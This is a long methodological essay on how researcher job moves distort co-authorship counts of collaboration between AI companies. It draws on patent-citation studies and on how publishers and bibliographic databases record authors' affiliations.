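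Excluding only the second-address papers would keep 79% of the international total, and also excluding every paper with a possible emigrant would keep 31%. The stricter rule removes too many papers, because some of them also have foreign authors with no connection to Russia. Among AI papers, a rule this strict would remove *The Attacker Moves Second*, even though that paper would probably have linked OpenAI with Google if nobody had moved.

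### From universities to AI companies

People in both settings get used to working with each other and hear about jobs through people they know, so both patterns probably exist at AI companies. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because much of the best evidence on moves excludes the people whose careers most resemble those of AI researchers. Campbell and colleagues left out scientists who had moved between universities and industry, because companies publish for commercial reasons and their output isn't comparable. The 2026 study of professors also excludes anyone who left academia.

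Campbell and colleagues note that British scientists who win a competitive grant can take it with them to a new university. An AI company, by contrast, normally keeps the code, data and computing power when an employee leaves, and the employee must still protect its secrets. Former colleagues at two competing companies can write up finished experiments fairly easily, but starting new ones together is much harder. They probably keep a smaller share of their ties than the 27.9% in the Scopus study, and a larger share of their joint papers may come from work done before the move.

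There is some evidence that ties with companies don't last as long as ties between universities. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) mapped the links formed between two organisations in Austria when a researcher held posts at both. Universities formed a dense and lasting core, but links with companies, hospitals and government were often short-lived. These links come from researchers who hold two posts at once, though, and former colleagues at rival companies may behave differently.

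Secrecy also makes it harder to tell when a tie has ended. Two biologists who stop publishing together have usually stopped working together, but two AI researchers may still talk every week about work that neither company lets them publish. Paper approval could have a similar effect, since a company may be more willing to approve a paper its own staff have already finished than a new project with a competitor's employee. Co-authorship data would then include papers left over from earlier work but miss many of the continuing contacts.

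Very long author lists are another problem, because the people on them may hardly know each other. For this reason, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues dropped papers with more than 26 authors, and Campbell and colleagues used only those with fewer than 20 co-authors. Either rule would remove the 58-author Codex paper and the false links it creates, but also many of the papers in which AI companies describe their main models.

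Moves towards co-authors should look more common in AI, even if co-authors don't influence where people go, because there are hundreds of universities but only a handful of leading AI laboratories. A researcher who chooses at random among five rival laboratories, and has co-authors at two of them, has a 40% chance of joining a co-author. That is close to the 42% that Campbell and colleagues found. Reputation may make such moves less common. Rottenkolber and colleagues found that highly ranked universities relied less on existing ties when they recruited, and the best-known AI laboratories also have plenty of applicants to choose from.

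AI research also moves faster than the life sciences. Because authors post preprints quickly, most papers left over from the old job should appear within about a year of a move, unless a company holds them back. Jobs are shorter too. At a leaving rate of 15% a year, about 53% of researchers would leave within five years. A five-year window like Campbell and colleagues' would therefore often reach back into a previous job, and many of the "outside" co-authors counted in it would be former colleagues.

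## Patent studies: how much exchange between firms remains once moves are counted

Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure how much companies learn from one another. Most companies publish few papers, so economists used patents. A patent lists its inventors, where they live and the company that applied for it, and it cites earlier patents to show which parts of the invention are new. If a patent from Company B cites one from Company A, B's inventors may have learned something from A's, or B may have hired the inventor named on A's patent.

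### Citing patents and their controls

Many of these studies asked whether knowledge passes more easily between companies in the same place. Counting local citations isn't enough to answer this. If much of the medical-device industry is in Boston, a Boston patent for such a device will receive many citations from Boston even if nobody there talks to anyone at another company. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, dealt with this by adding a control group. Their test has four steps:

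1. Choose a set of original patents and find the later patents that cite them.
2. Drop every citation in which the same company owns both patents.
3. For each citing patent, choose a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that doesn't cite the original.
4. Compare how often the citing patents and the controls come from the same place as the original.

The controls show how many citing patents would be local simply because the industry is local. *"Cross-Firm" Inventors and Social Networks* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2005) reports that the citing patents in the 1993 study were up to twice as likely as the controls to come from the same state as the cited patent, and up to six times as likely to come from the same metropolitan area.

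The result depends on how closely the controls match the citing patents. Thompson and Fox-Kean later objected that the technology classes were too broad, so a citing patent and its control might belong to different industries concentrated in different cities. *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, which applies the test to US patents from 1976 to 2015, therefore uses several measures of technological closeness to choose controls.

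Patent citations are also an imperfect record of learning. Examiners and lawyers add many of them, sometimes linking inventors who had never heard of each other's work. Even a citation that reflects real learning doesn't show how the knowledge passed from one inventor to another.

### Inventors who cite their own earlier patents

Suppose Rossi patents a valve at one company, joins another across town, and patents a better valve that cites the first patent. Jaffe's second step doesn't remove this citation, because different companies own the two patents. The citation looks like local learning between companies, much as a carried-over paper looks like cooperation between laboratories.

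Breschi and Lissoni measured how much difference inventors who patent for more than one organisation make. About 15% of the 21,526 Italian inventors in their database had done so. Of those who had patented for exactly two organisations, 91% had the same home city throughout. Some were employees who changed jobs, but others were consultants or academics who sold inventions to several companies, and the patents don't show who belonged to which group.

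The test sample contained 366 Italian patents from 1987 to 1989 and 483 citations to them from other Italian organisations by the end of 1996. Breschi and Lissoni first repeated Jaffe's test. They then removed the pairs of patents that shared an inventor, and finally the pairs connected by a chain of co-inventors. Whenever they removed a citing patent or its control, they removed the other too.

The table gives the share of citing patents from the same place as the patent they cite, followed by the share of controls.

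| Pairs included | Same city | Same province | Same region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 483 | 25.1% / 17.4% | 38.7% / 29.8% | 53.8% / 40.6% |
| No shared inventor (399) | 12.5% / 12.5% | 27.8% / 25.8% | 46.1% / 37.8% |
| No chain of co-inventors either (331) | 8.5% / 10.9% | 21.8% / 22.7% | 40.2% / 33.8% |

Removing inventors' citations of their own patents eliminated the whole difference within cities. Of the 483 citing patents, 76 shared an inventor with the patent they cited, and 70 of those 76 came from the same city. Only 17 of the controls shared an inventor with the original patent.

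To measure the chains, Breschi and Lissoni treated two inventors as one step apart if they had worked on the same patent. If Rossi worked with Bianchi and Bianchi worked with Conti, then Rossi and Conti are two steps apart. The distance between two patents is the smallest number of steps between any inventor on one and any inventor on the other, or zero if they share an inventor. The chains include only patents from before the year of the citing patent, so the connection had to exist before the citation. In companion work from 2004, they found that a citation became less likely as the chain grew longer. Beyond four steps, it was no more likely than between inventors with no connection.

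The difference within regions was more persistent, falling from 13.2 percentage points to 8.3 after the first correction and 6.4 after the second. About half of it remained, although the last figure is only just statistically significant. The sample is also too small to rule out a remaining difference within cities. After the first correction, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between citing patents and controls runs from 0.65 to 1.56, which is consistent with a fairly large effect in either direction.

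Movers and consultants citing themselves account for 76 of the 483 citations, or 16%, and chains of co-inventors connect another 12%. The other 73% have no known personal connection, so it would be wrong to conclude that companies learned from each other only by hiring. The corrections mostly remove the advantage of being nearby. Many of the citations in the 73% may come from examiners, so that figure is not an estimate of real exchange, but the 16% is a useful example of how often an apparent link between firms can involve the same person on both sides.

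In *Mobility of skilled workers and coinvention networks*, Breschi and Lissoni (2009) did a similar analysis of European Patent Office applications by American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry. Controlling for mobile inventors and their co-inventors again greatly reduced the effect of proximity, which makes it less likely that the Italian result came from a few prolific people in a small country. They attribute both results to inventors seldom moving house when they change companies, which keeps their knowledge and contacts in the area.

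The correction could be larger in software. *Spatial patterns of inventors' mobility* (Breschi and Lenzi, 2010) cites research finding that software inventors move between companies more than inventors in other fields.

### Citations from the place an inventor left

Excluding self-citations leaves open whether people who move stay in touch with those they left behind. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2003) tested this with North American patents from 1990 in *Gone But Not Forgotten*, a working paper published as an article in 2006. They examined whether patents by inventors who had previously patented in a different metropolitan area received extra citations from that area. They excluded citations by the inventors and by the company that owned the patent.

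About 5.1% of the citing patents came from the inventor's former area, compared with 3.4% of the controls. The ratio can also be read in the other direction, by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{citation} \mid \text{former area})}{P(\text{citation})} = \frac{P(\text{former area} \mid \text{citation})}{P(\text{former area})} = \frac{5.1}{3.4} = 1.5.$$

Having once lived in the same area made a citation about 50% more likely, if the controls reasonably approximate what would have happened otherwise.

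Distance may confound this result, because people tend to move to nearby cities, and nearby cities may exchange more ideas anyway. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues matched each former area with another that was about as far from the inventor's new home and had a similar number of patents. For someone who had moved from Portland to Austin, for example, they used Seattle. The share of citing patents that came from the real former areas was 1.6 percentage points higher than the share of control patents that did. For the matched areas, the difference was 0.6 points. Distance could therefore explain over a third of the effect, but probably not all of it.

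These citations are evidence that knowledge travels back to the place an inventor left as well as to the new employer. But the study followed moves between cities, and Breschi and Lenzi found that only half of American inventors' moves between areas involved a change of company, so some of the movers in the 1990 data had probably kept their employer. The people citing the movers may also have been neighbours from other companies rather than former colleagues. Breschi, Lenzi and colleagues (2010) revisited the question in *The geography of knowledge spillovers* using chains of co-inventors, and concluded that knowledge passes through these networks to both an inventor's new location and the old one.

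Having lived in the same area raised the chance that one inventor would cite another by 63% if their patents were in different fields and by 36% if they were in the same field. Agrawal and colleagues had predicted this difference, because specialists in one field already meet at conferences and read the same journals. Most AI researchers at competing laboratories work in the same field, so the 36% figure is probably the better guide for them.

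Agrawal and colleagues also considered whether people who expect to move bother to form ties at all. In their model, a tie is worth $k$ a year while two people live in the same place and $k^*$ a year after they separate. If $m$ is the yearly chance of separation and $r$ is the interest rate, the tie is worth

$$V = \frac{k + (m/r)\,k^*}{m + r}.$$

If ties lose value after a separation ($k^* < k$), a higher chance of moving makes them less worth forming. Inventors who were about to move had the smallest excess of citations from their current area, which gives this some support. Researchers at AI companies change jobs often and have to keep secrets when they do, and in this model both lower the value of a tie. But a friend at a competitor may still be valuable for advice about published research or for finding the next job.

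### Job changes that patents miss

All of these corrections depend on detecting who moved. Lenzi (2009), in *Patterns and determinants of skilled workers' mobility*, surveyed Italian inventors in the pharmaceutical industry and found that their patents rarely reflected their careers and often underestimated how much they moved.

Breschi and Lenzi explain how patents can miss moves between companies. If an inventor patents something at one company, works at a second without patenting anything, and then patents something at a third, the patents show one move, from the first company to the third, although there were two. An inventor with a single patent can't appear to move at all, and 62% of the American inventors in their data had only one. Among those with two or more patents, about 35% had patented for more than one company.

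Patents can also suggest moves that never happened. A professor who consults for two companies, or an employee whose company merged with another, may appear to have changed employers.

If patents miss real moves, Breschi and Lissoni's corrections remove too little, and some of the remaining local citations may come from people who changed jobs. The chains also omit colleagues who never patented anything together. But connections in the chains never expire, so two people who last spoke in 1980 still count as connected in 1995. The omissions make the correction too small and the permanent connections make it too large, and the published figures don't show which error is larger.

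An analyst who reconstructs AI researchers' careers from bylines would face the same problem. Schulman spent only about six months at Anthropic, so his papers might not show that he worked there.

### Knowledge that a company buys by hiring

Economists agree that inventors take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but disagree about whether to call this a knowledge spillover. In the strict sense, a spillover is something a company learns from another without paying for it. In *Mobility and Social Networks* (2003), an earlier version of the Italian study, Breschi and Lissoni argue that hiring may not meet this definition, because the new employer pays for the inventor's technical knowledge and contacts through wages. There is no spillover if the wages cover their full value, and even if they cover less, the company has made a good bargain in the labour market but has still paid for what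 it learned.

The old employer may have been compensated too. *International Knowledge Flows*, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, describes a study by Moen of technical workers at research-intensive companies in Norway. These workers accepted lower wages early in their careers in exchange for higher wages later, so they may in effect have been paying their first employers for what they learned there.

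Hiring can still spread knowledge further than employers have paid for. In the Italian data, inventors who appeared on both patents had worked with a different team each time, so their new colleagues probably learned something from them and could later take it to a third company. Breschi and Lissoni also mention von Hippel's work on engineers at different companies who give each other free advice, which their employers tolerate as long as they get useful information in return. This exchange of advice is more like a new project between former colleagues than a carried-over paper.

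*International Knowledge Flows* treats the movement of researchers as a measure of the direction and amount of knowledge passing between places. This works because researchers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. But job changes are a confounder when the aim is to measure cooperation, so the same method can't be used there.

### A matched comparison for AI papers

The patent method could be adapted to estimate how many cross-lab papers depend on earlier job changes. An analyst would randomly sample cross-lab papers and pick one pair of authors at competing companies from each. Using every pair would give too much weight to papers with long author lists, such as the Codex paper, which has 212 such pairs.

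For each pair of co-authors, the analyst would look for control pairs at the same two companies in the same year. The people in the control pairs should work on similar subjects and publish about as much, but not have written together. The analyst would then check how many pairs in each group had shared an employer before the co-authored work began.

Suppose 40% of the co-authors had shared an employer, compared with 10% of the controls. Out of 100 pairs of co-authors, 60 would have no shared employer in their past. The controls contain one pair of former colleagues for every nine other pairs, so alongside those 60 we would expect about 7 pairs of former colleagues if their history made no difference. There are 40, an excess of about 33. If $s$ is the share of former colleagues among co-authors and $u$ is the share among controls, the excess as a fraction of all co-author pairs is

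$$\frac{s-u}{1-u} = \frac{0.40-0.10}{1-0.10} \approx 0.33.$$

About a third of the cross-lab pairs would then exist because of a shared past, provided the controls are good enough.

Finding good controls would be the hardest part. If the analyst matched people only by whether they worked on machine learning, the effect of having been colleagues would look larger than it is, because former colleagues also tend to share a specialism. A narrower match might leave nobody to compare them with. In 2019, for example, few people at Google or OpenAI were studying the inside of image-recognition networks, and several of them had been colleagues. It would be sensible to try several definitions of a subject, as in the later patent research, and see how much the answer changes.

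The result would not be the share of papers that falsely suggest cooperation, since *Activation Atlas* would probably count towards the excess even though both companies supported the work. Pairs with no shared employer might also be connected through a mutual co-author or the same university, for example. Breschi and Lissoni's chains could help to find these connections.

An analyst could also apply Jaffe's original test to citations between laboratories, to study the flow of knowledge rather than cooperation. The analyst would compare how often Anthropic's papers cite OpenAI's with how often similar papers from elsewhere do, and then remove authors' citations of their own work. For example, if Kaplan cited *Scaling Laws for Transfer* in an Anthropic paper, the citation would link two companies but would mostly reflect his knowledge of his own work.

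Either test would need dated career histories for researchers at each laboratory, including those who never wrote with a competitor, because the controls would come from them. It would also need each paper's subject, each author's address and an estimate of when the work took place. Even with perfect records, 100 cross-lab papers would give only a rough answer. In the example above, the excess could plausibly be from 23% to 44%, before allowing for error in the controls.

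It isn't clear whether anyone has used papers from AI laboratories to test how much exchange remains once moves are counted. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues built their networks of AI companies from hires, not joint papers. The closest published test may be *Collaborative patents and the mobility of knowledge workers*, a study of co-inventors in European biotechnology. It found that two inventors in different places started working together sooner if they had once been in the same area, even after controlling for several other kinds of connection. The effect was stronger where those other connections were weak or missing. But a shared area is a much looser tie than a shared employer, and because the sample consists of co-inventors, the result mainly concerns how soon people collaborate rather than whether they do.

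## What databases and publishers record as an author's employer

To apply the patent method to AI papers, an analyst would need to know every author's employer. Analysts usually get this from a database, which takes it from a publisher's records or from the paper itself, where an author typed it in. The recorded employer can change or disappear at any of these steps.

### What journals ask authors to print

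Many journals have a rule for authors who change jobs before their paper comes out. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, tells them in a *Guide for authors* to keep the address where they "actually did the work" as their main affiliation, and lets them add their present address in a footnote. *AI Open*, an artificial intelligence journal that follows Elsevier's ethics policy, has the same rule in its *Guide for Authors* as of 2026. If Ito and Weber had sent their paper there, the byline should have listed both at Lab A, perhaps with a footnote saying Ito was now at Lab B.

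Authors who use American Psychological Association (APA) style report a change of affiliation in a separate author note, according to ACG Library. Editor World's *APA Title Page* describes the note as covering changes between the research and the submission. A move during peer review would therefore not need a note.

Cambridge University Press's *Author affiliations* defines an affiliation more broadly, as the institution where the research took place or one that supported or approved it. For an AI paper, these could be different companies if, for example, a researcher did the experiments at Lab A but needed Lab B's permission to publish them. Cambridge lets authors who moved before submission add their new employer, but suggests thanking it in the acknowledgements instead, because the affiliation should show who is accountable for the research. For articles that don't report research, Cambridge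 asks for each author's current employer. If two colleagues wrote a policy commentary at one company and one of them has since joined another, the commentary would list both companies.

Some journals have asked for current addresses even on research papers. *Address, affiliate, attribute* (Occam's Typewriter, 2014) quotes Nature's instruction at the time to "ensure addresses and affiliations are current". Ito and Weber's paper could therefore have counted as a cross-lab paper if published in Nature, but as a Lab A paper if published in an Elsevier journal.

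Authors don't always know or follow the rules. The blogger at Occam's Typewriter compiled an institute's publication list and kept finding papers that gave the institute's address although their authors had written them before joining. This was rarely clear from the printed addresses. One author had used the new address because the old email account no longer worked. The blogger guessed, without measuring, that about 10% of papers have this kind of wrong address.

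Submission software can also list an author's new employer on work done before the move. Cambridge's systems copy each author's institution from the author's user account, so someone who updates the account after changing jobs may submit an earlier paper under the new affiliation without noticing. Cambridge locks the affiliation at submission, and authors need approval to change it later.

AI Open recently began collecting more useful information for detecting job changes. For manuscripts submitted after 1 January 2026, it asks authors to disclose any employment that could influence their work, or appear to, if they held it within three years of beginning that work. But a former employer would appear in the declaration of interests, so a program that reads only the byline will miss it.

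### Conference papers and public job histories

These journal rules have little effect on AI laboratories, whose researchers publish mostly in preprints and at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has detailed rules about who can be an author but leaves the choice of employer open. Its list of frequently asked questions lets authors reorder their names after acceptance but not add or remove anyone, and it has no answer about which employer to print (NeurIPS, 2025). The NeurIPS (2026) template has a footnote for further information about an author, which could hold a note like the one in the Codex paper about where former employees did the work.

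NeurIPS reviews papers anonymously, so authors add their names and employers to the final version only after the conference accepts it. Anyone who changes jobs during the review then has to decide which employer to name. If 15% of authors leave their employer each year, about a quarter of six-author papers would have at least one author leave during a four-month review.

NeurIPS collects the information needed to detect these moves but keeps it separate from the papers. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires every author to have an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. The profile includes a public history of the author's education and jobs, and NeurIPS uses the last three years of it to stop people from reviewing their colleagues' papers. NeurIPS asks authors to list every affiliation, even consulting for one day a week. Under this rule, Christiano's 2016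 profile should have listed both OpenAI and Berkeley.

OpenReview profiles may be the best public source of dated job histories for AI researchers. Authors have a reason to keep them accurate because NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date. But authors write the profiles themselves, and NeurIPS has little reason to check jobs that ended more than three years ago.

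### What the databases keep

arXiv lets authors add an affiliation to a paper's record but doesn't require one, so analysts usually have to extract it from the PDF. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) did this for about 9,000 of the most-cited AI preprints from January to September 2023. They used a program called GROBID, whose documentation gives an accuracy of 85.8% for extracting affiliations and addresses. If GROBID had an independent 85.8% chance of reading each address correctly, it would get both addresses right on about 74% of papers with two ($0.858^2 \approx 0.74$).

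This figure is only a rough guide to how many cross-lab papers the program would miss, because Zhang and colleagues took it from the documentation and didn't test it on their own papers. Some errors may also be harmless, such as a wrong postcode beside the right company. But they could use only 7,478 papers after dropping those with damaged files or institutions they couldn't identify. They dropped some papers because an affiliation was abbreviated and had no address. AI companies often print only a short name, so their papers may have been especially likely to be dropped.

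DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, lists a paper's authors, title and venue, but not the employers printed on the paper. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used DBLP and a similar archive of language research to find 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics. They linked people who had written papers together, whatever their employers. Such a network doesn't change when someone changes jobs, so it would show Olah and Carter as co-authors throughout their moves from Google to OpenAI, but it can't show which collaborations span two companies.

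A Google Scholar profile shows an employer that the researcher typed in, usually the current one. Anyone who applies that employer to every paper listed on the profile is using current-employer coding.

OpenAlex, a free database of scientific papers, stores the author affiliations for each paper. It also gives each author a "last known" institution, taken from their most recent paper with an affiliation. That institution may not be where the author worked when an older paper was published. It may also be out of date, because a researcher who has published nothing since changing jobs will still appear at the previous employer.

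Elsevier's database Scopus also keeps the printed affiliations, but analysts have to clean them. Schlager and colleagues found duplicate entries in different languages, incomplete addresses and many versions of the same department. Two researchers independently matched the records to 1,647 Austrian organisations, then compared their results and settled the differences. A list of AI companies would be much shorter, but someone would still have to match the various names that Google's researchers give for their employer.

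After cleaning the data, Schlager and colleagues tried to remove double affiliations that came from visits and job changes. They kept a link between two organisations only if the same author had listed both and did so again at least two years later. This reduced the number of links by about a third, from 44,298 to 29,881. Job changes can't explain the whole reduction, because the data ended in 2023 and the rule would also have removed any real double post that began in 2022.

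### The missing Anthropic papers

A database can also have no papers from a company. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They took most of their data from OpenAlex. They reported in a footnote that it contained no papers from Anthropic, but in their appendix they described its coverage of Anthropic and OpenAI as sometimes sparse. They filled the gap with papers from the two companies' websites.

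OpenAlex probably contains some of Anthropic's papers, since Strauss and colleagues note that it includes most papers on arXiv. They searched it by institution, using a standard code for each one. Such a search finds none of Anthropic's papers if the company's code isn't attached to them. Joint papers by OpenAI and Anthropic would then appear to come from OpenAI alone. The results would leave out the Codex paper's 212 false links, but also any real cooperation between the two companies.

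It isn't clear whether OpenAlex has since fixed this. Its records change continually, so an analyst working in late 2026 should first check whether it links a few well-known papers to Anthropic. If it now does, comparing old and new searches could show a sudden apparent rise in cooperation with Anthropic that came only from better records.

When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed one. This is sensible for counting papers, but it favours the later affiliation. If Ito listed Lab A on the preprint and Lab B on the conference version, the dataset would keep Lab B.

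### One paper under several counting methods

Studies of AI laboratories differ in how they credit papers to companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. It included papers that Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI had published on their websites, and papers whose first author listed one of the three as an affiliation, regardless of where the other authors worked.

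Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of four authors were at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. An author with several affiliations counted towards only one. They chose an institution from their list of 11 if the author had named one, and otherwise the author's first affiliation. They don't say how they chose when an author named two institutions on the list.

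Suppose Kim and Novak work at Google DeepMind and Okafor works at OpenAI. They write a paper with Silva, who was at Google DeepMind during the research and has just moved to OpenAI. The next table shows how the paper would score depending on which employer Silva lists on it. Where there are two numbers, Google's comes first.

| Method | Silva prints Google | Silva prints OpenAI | Silva prints both |
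|---|---|---|---|
| One full count per company | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Equal share per company | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Either result |
| Delaney and colleagues, Kim first | Google | Google | Google |
| Delaney and colleagues, Silva first | Google | OpenAI | Either company |
| Pairs spanning both companies | 3 | 4 | 5 |

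Full counts and equal shares give the same result whatever affiliation Silva lists, because Okafor already links the paper to OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues' method credits a quarter of the paper to OpenAI instead of Google if Silva lists the new affiliation. If Silva lists both companies, every pair of authors except Kim and Novak links the two. Delaney and colleagues' rule usually gives the same result, but it can assign the whole paper to a different company if the person who moved is the first author. If OpenAI also put the paper on its website, the paper would qualify as an OpenAI paper even with Kim as first author.

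When each author has one affiliation, the fractional shares contain enough information to recover the number of cross-lab pairs. If a paper has $n$ authors, and companies A and B have shares $s_A$ and $s_B$, the number of pairs between them is

$$n^2 s_A s_B.$$

With four authors and shares of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives $16 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 3$, as in the table. An analyst could therefore count links between companies using a dataset like that of Strauss and colleagues, although they built theirs to compare research output.

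Equal shares are much less stable when the mover is the only author linking the paper to the second company. Without Okafor, Google would get all the credit if Silva listed the old address. If Silva listed the new one, OpenAI would get half the credit under equal shares and a third if credit were divided by author. The difference between the two methods is larger for long author lists. Zhang and colleagues used equal shares for their larger sample, which would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Zipline a third each of the credit for the Codex paper. Dividing by author would give Anthropic 4 out of 58, or about 7%.

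Sorting papers into categories can also hide cross-lab work. Zhang and colleagues report that companies never collaborated with each other on the 40 most influential papers in their data. But they put each paper in only one category, and apparently classed any paper with both company and university authors as a collaboration between industry and academia. One of the 40, the paper on StarCoder, a model for writing programs, had 67 authors from universities and several companies, including Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Zhang and colleagues' count is therefore better read as showing that none of the 40 was a collaboration between companies alone.

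The way a study defines a company can also make an author seem to change employers. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and then counted the combined Google DeepMind. Under the first-author rule, a paper with Carlini as first author could qualify in May 2023 but not in March, although he had not changed jobs.

### Inferring a move from two papers in a row

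An analyst without access to job histories can try to reconstruct them from bylines. In *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025) did this for 157,470 people in OpenAlex who had listed an Indian institution at some point. They put each person's papers in order of publication and recorded a move when the same new institution appeared on two consecutive papers. If a paper gave several affiliations for the person, as about 10% did, they used the one listed first.

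Requiring two papers keeps a program from mistaking one visit or leftover paper for a job change and counting one real move as three. But the rule also makes the recorded dates of moves later. Muniyandi Sankaralingam, one of the two researchers whose careers Siraj and colleagues use as examples, began a postdoctoral job at Ewha Womans University in Seoul in 2014. His reconstructed career has him starting there on 17 November 2015, about 10 to 23 months late. The date for his next job was more accurate. He left Seoul in 2018, and the reconstruction has him starting the new post in January 2019.

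The usual delay depends on how often someone publishes. Suppose a researcher publishes $\lambda$ papers a year at random times, and each paper appears $L$ years after the work. If leftover papers keep the old address, the second paper with the new one appears on average

$$L + \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

years after the move. With two papers a year and a nine-month wait, this is 1.75 years. An analyst who dates the move to the first of the two papers instead would still be 1.25 years late. The delay is shorter if the researcher prints the new employer on leftover papers, because they can reveal the move almost at once. Unfortunately, this is also the practice that creates false links between companies.

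Short jobs may never appear. If a job lasts $T$ years, the chance that it produces fewer than two papers is

$$e^{-\lambda T}(1 + \lambda T).$$

A researcher who averages two papers a year has a 74% chance of publishing fewer than two during a six-month stay like Schulman's at Anthropic, 41% during a one-year stay and 9% during a two-year stay. The chance of missing the job is at least this high, because the rule needs two papers in a row and a paper left over from an earlier job can come between them.

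Leiden Madtrics' *Where do scholars move?* counts researchers as mobile if their papers from 2015 to 2018 list more than one institution, so one paper from each employer is enough. At an average university, 22% of researchers were mobile when the count covered only the roughly 1,200 universities in the Leiden Ranking, and 38% when it also covered hospitals, government laboratories and other organisations. The rule can detect shorter jobs, but it also counts people who hold two posts at once as mobile. French universities had especially high rates in the wider count, probably because many of their researchers also have ties to the national research organisation, CNRS.

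Both methods depend on the database recognising that all the papers belong to the same person. The matching program in Dimensions, the database used for the Leiden figures, is better at avoiding false matches than at finding every paper by a researcher. If it splits one researcher's work into two profiles, one for each employer, neither method detects the move.

Studies that reconstruct careers from papers can also miss moves to secretive companies. Siraj and colleagues excluded papers that followed an unusually long gap in a researcher's publications, because such gaps can distort the reconstructed career. If someone publishes regularly at a university, joins an AI company that approves few papers, and publishes again three years later, the filter could remove the first paper that names the company. If the company never approved another, the researcher would appear to have stayed at the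 university.

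## Rules for dating an affiliation, tried on the same papers

Schulman worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab between August 2024 and February 2025. An analyst who knew the exact dates of all three jobs would still have to decide which company to credit with a paper from those months, and the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

### Five rules

Each of the first four rules below assigns one employer to every author. The look-back rule starts from the employers printed on the paper and removes some pairs of authors.

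- Byline rule: use the employer printed beside the author's name.
- Submission rule: use the author's employer on the day the authors first sent the paper to a preprint server, journal or conference.
- Work rule: use the author's employer during the research. If the author changed jobs partway through, use the employer where they did more of the work.
- Current-employer rule: use the author's employer today, which here means December 2026.
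- Look-back rule: use the byline, but drop any pair of authors who worked for the same company at the same time shortly before the paper appeared.

To state the look-back rule exactly, let $e_i(t)$ be the employer of author $i$ at time $t$, $p$ the date on which the paper first appeared and $k$ the window in years. The rule drops authors $i$ and $j$ if

$$e_i(t) = e_j(t) \quad \text{for some } t \text{ with } p-k \le t < p.$$

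The choice of $p$ can change the result. The second version of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is dated 25 July 2016, and Amodei may already have started at OpenAI by then. If so, using that date would exclude Amodei and Schulman as former colleagues, even though they wrote the paper at different companies and had shared an employer for less than a month.

### Results for five papers

The next table gives the number of pairs of authors at competing AI developers under each rule, with a look-back window of three years.

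| Paper | Byline | Submission | Work | Current employer | Look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| *Activation Atlas*, 2019 | 6 | Probably 6 | Probably 6 | Unknown | 0–2 |
| Codex paper, 2021 | 212 | 212 | 0 | Unknown | Close to 0 |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2026 | 20 | 8–20 | 8–20 | 20 | 7 |

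For the 2016 paper, every rule gives three pairs except the current-employer rule, which gives two, both between Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. If Christiano's internship counts as a job at OpenAI, the submission and work rules both give six pairs, and the byline rule still gives three.

All five rules give one pair of companies for "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", but the pair depends on the rule. Carlini and Schulman link Google with OpenAI under four of the rules. Under the current-employer rule they link Anthropic with Thinking Machines Lab, assuming that both still work there and that neither of their co-authors has joined a developer. An analyst who compared only the totals would miss this difference.

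The rules disagree most on the Codex paper. Four of its authors had left OpenAI for Anthropic by the time it appeared, so the submission rule gives the same 212 false links as the byline. The work rule removes them all. The look-back rule removes nearly all of them, but it leaves up to four for each person who joined OpenAI after the four had left, since they never overlapped. The current-employer rule would require tracing 58 people. Under that rule, Leike's move to Anthropic in 2024 would alone have raised the count from $53 \times 4 = 212$ to $52 \times 5 = 260$, so the number of false links grows as more people leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

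"Activation Atlas", unlike the Codex paper, was a real collaboration. Olah and Schubert probably did much of the work after they had joined OpenAI, and both companies announced it, so six pairs is a reasonable count. The look-back rule removes the four pairs known to have been colleagues at Google, and also the other two if Armstrong was at Google before Olah and Schubert left. The rule therefore gives almost the same result for this paper as for the Codex paper.

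The count for "The Attacker Moves Second" is uncertain because it is not known when work on it began. The count is 8 if Nasr and Carlini were both still at Google then and 20 if both had left. The look-back rule leaves only Xiao's pairs with Carlini and the six Google authors, provided those six overlapped with the two who left. The current-employer rule gives 20 if nobody has changed jobs since the conference programme came out.

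### The question each rule answers

The work rule is the best one for assigning credit, because it identifies the companies that paid for the researchers' time. It is also the best starting point for studying cooperation. If it gives no cross-lab pairs, staff of competing companies did not do the research together, whatever affiliations the byline lists. If it gives any, they did work together, but their managers may not have agreed to it.

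The submission rule shows where each author worked when the paper was submitted, and therefore which companies had a chance to object. This is some evidence that those companies tolerated the collaboration. The rule is fairly easy to apply at conferences with a fixed deadline. At NeurIPS, for example, a copy of the authors' OpenReview profiles from the day of the deadline should show every author's employer at submission.

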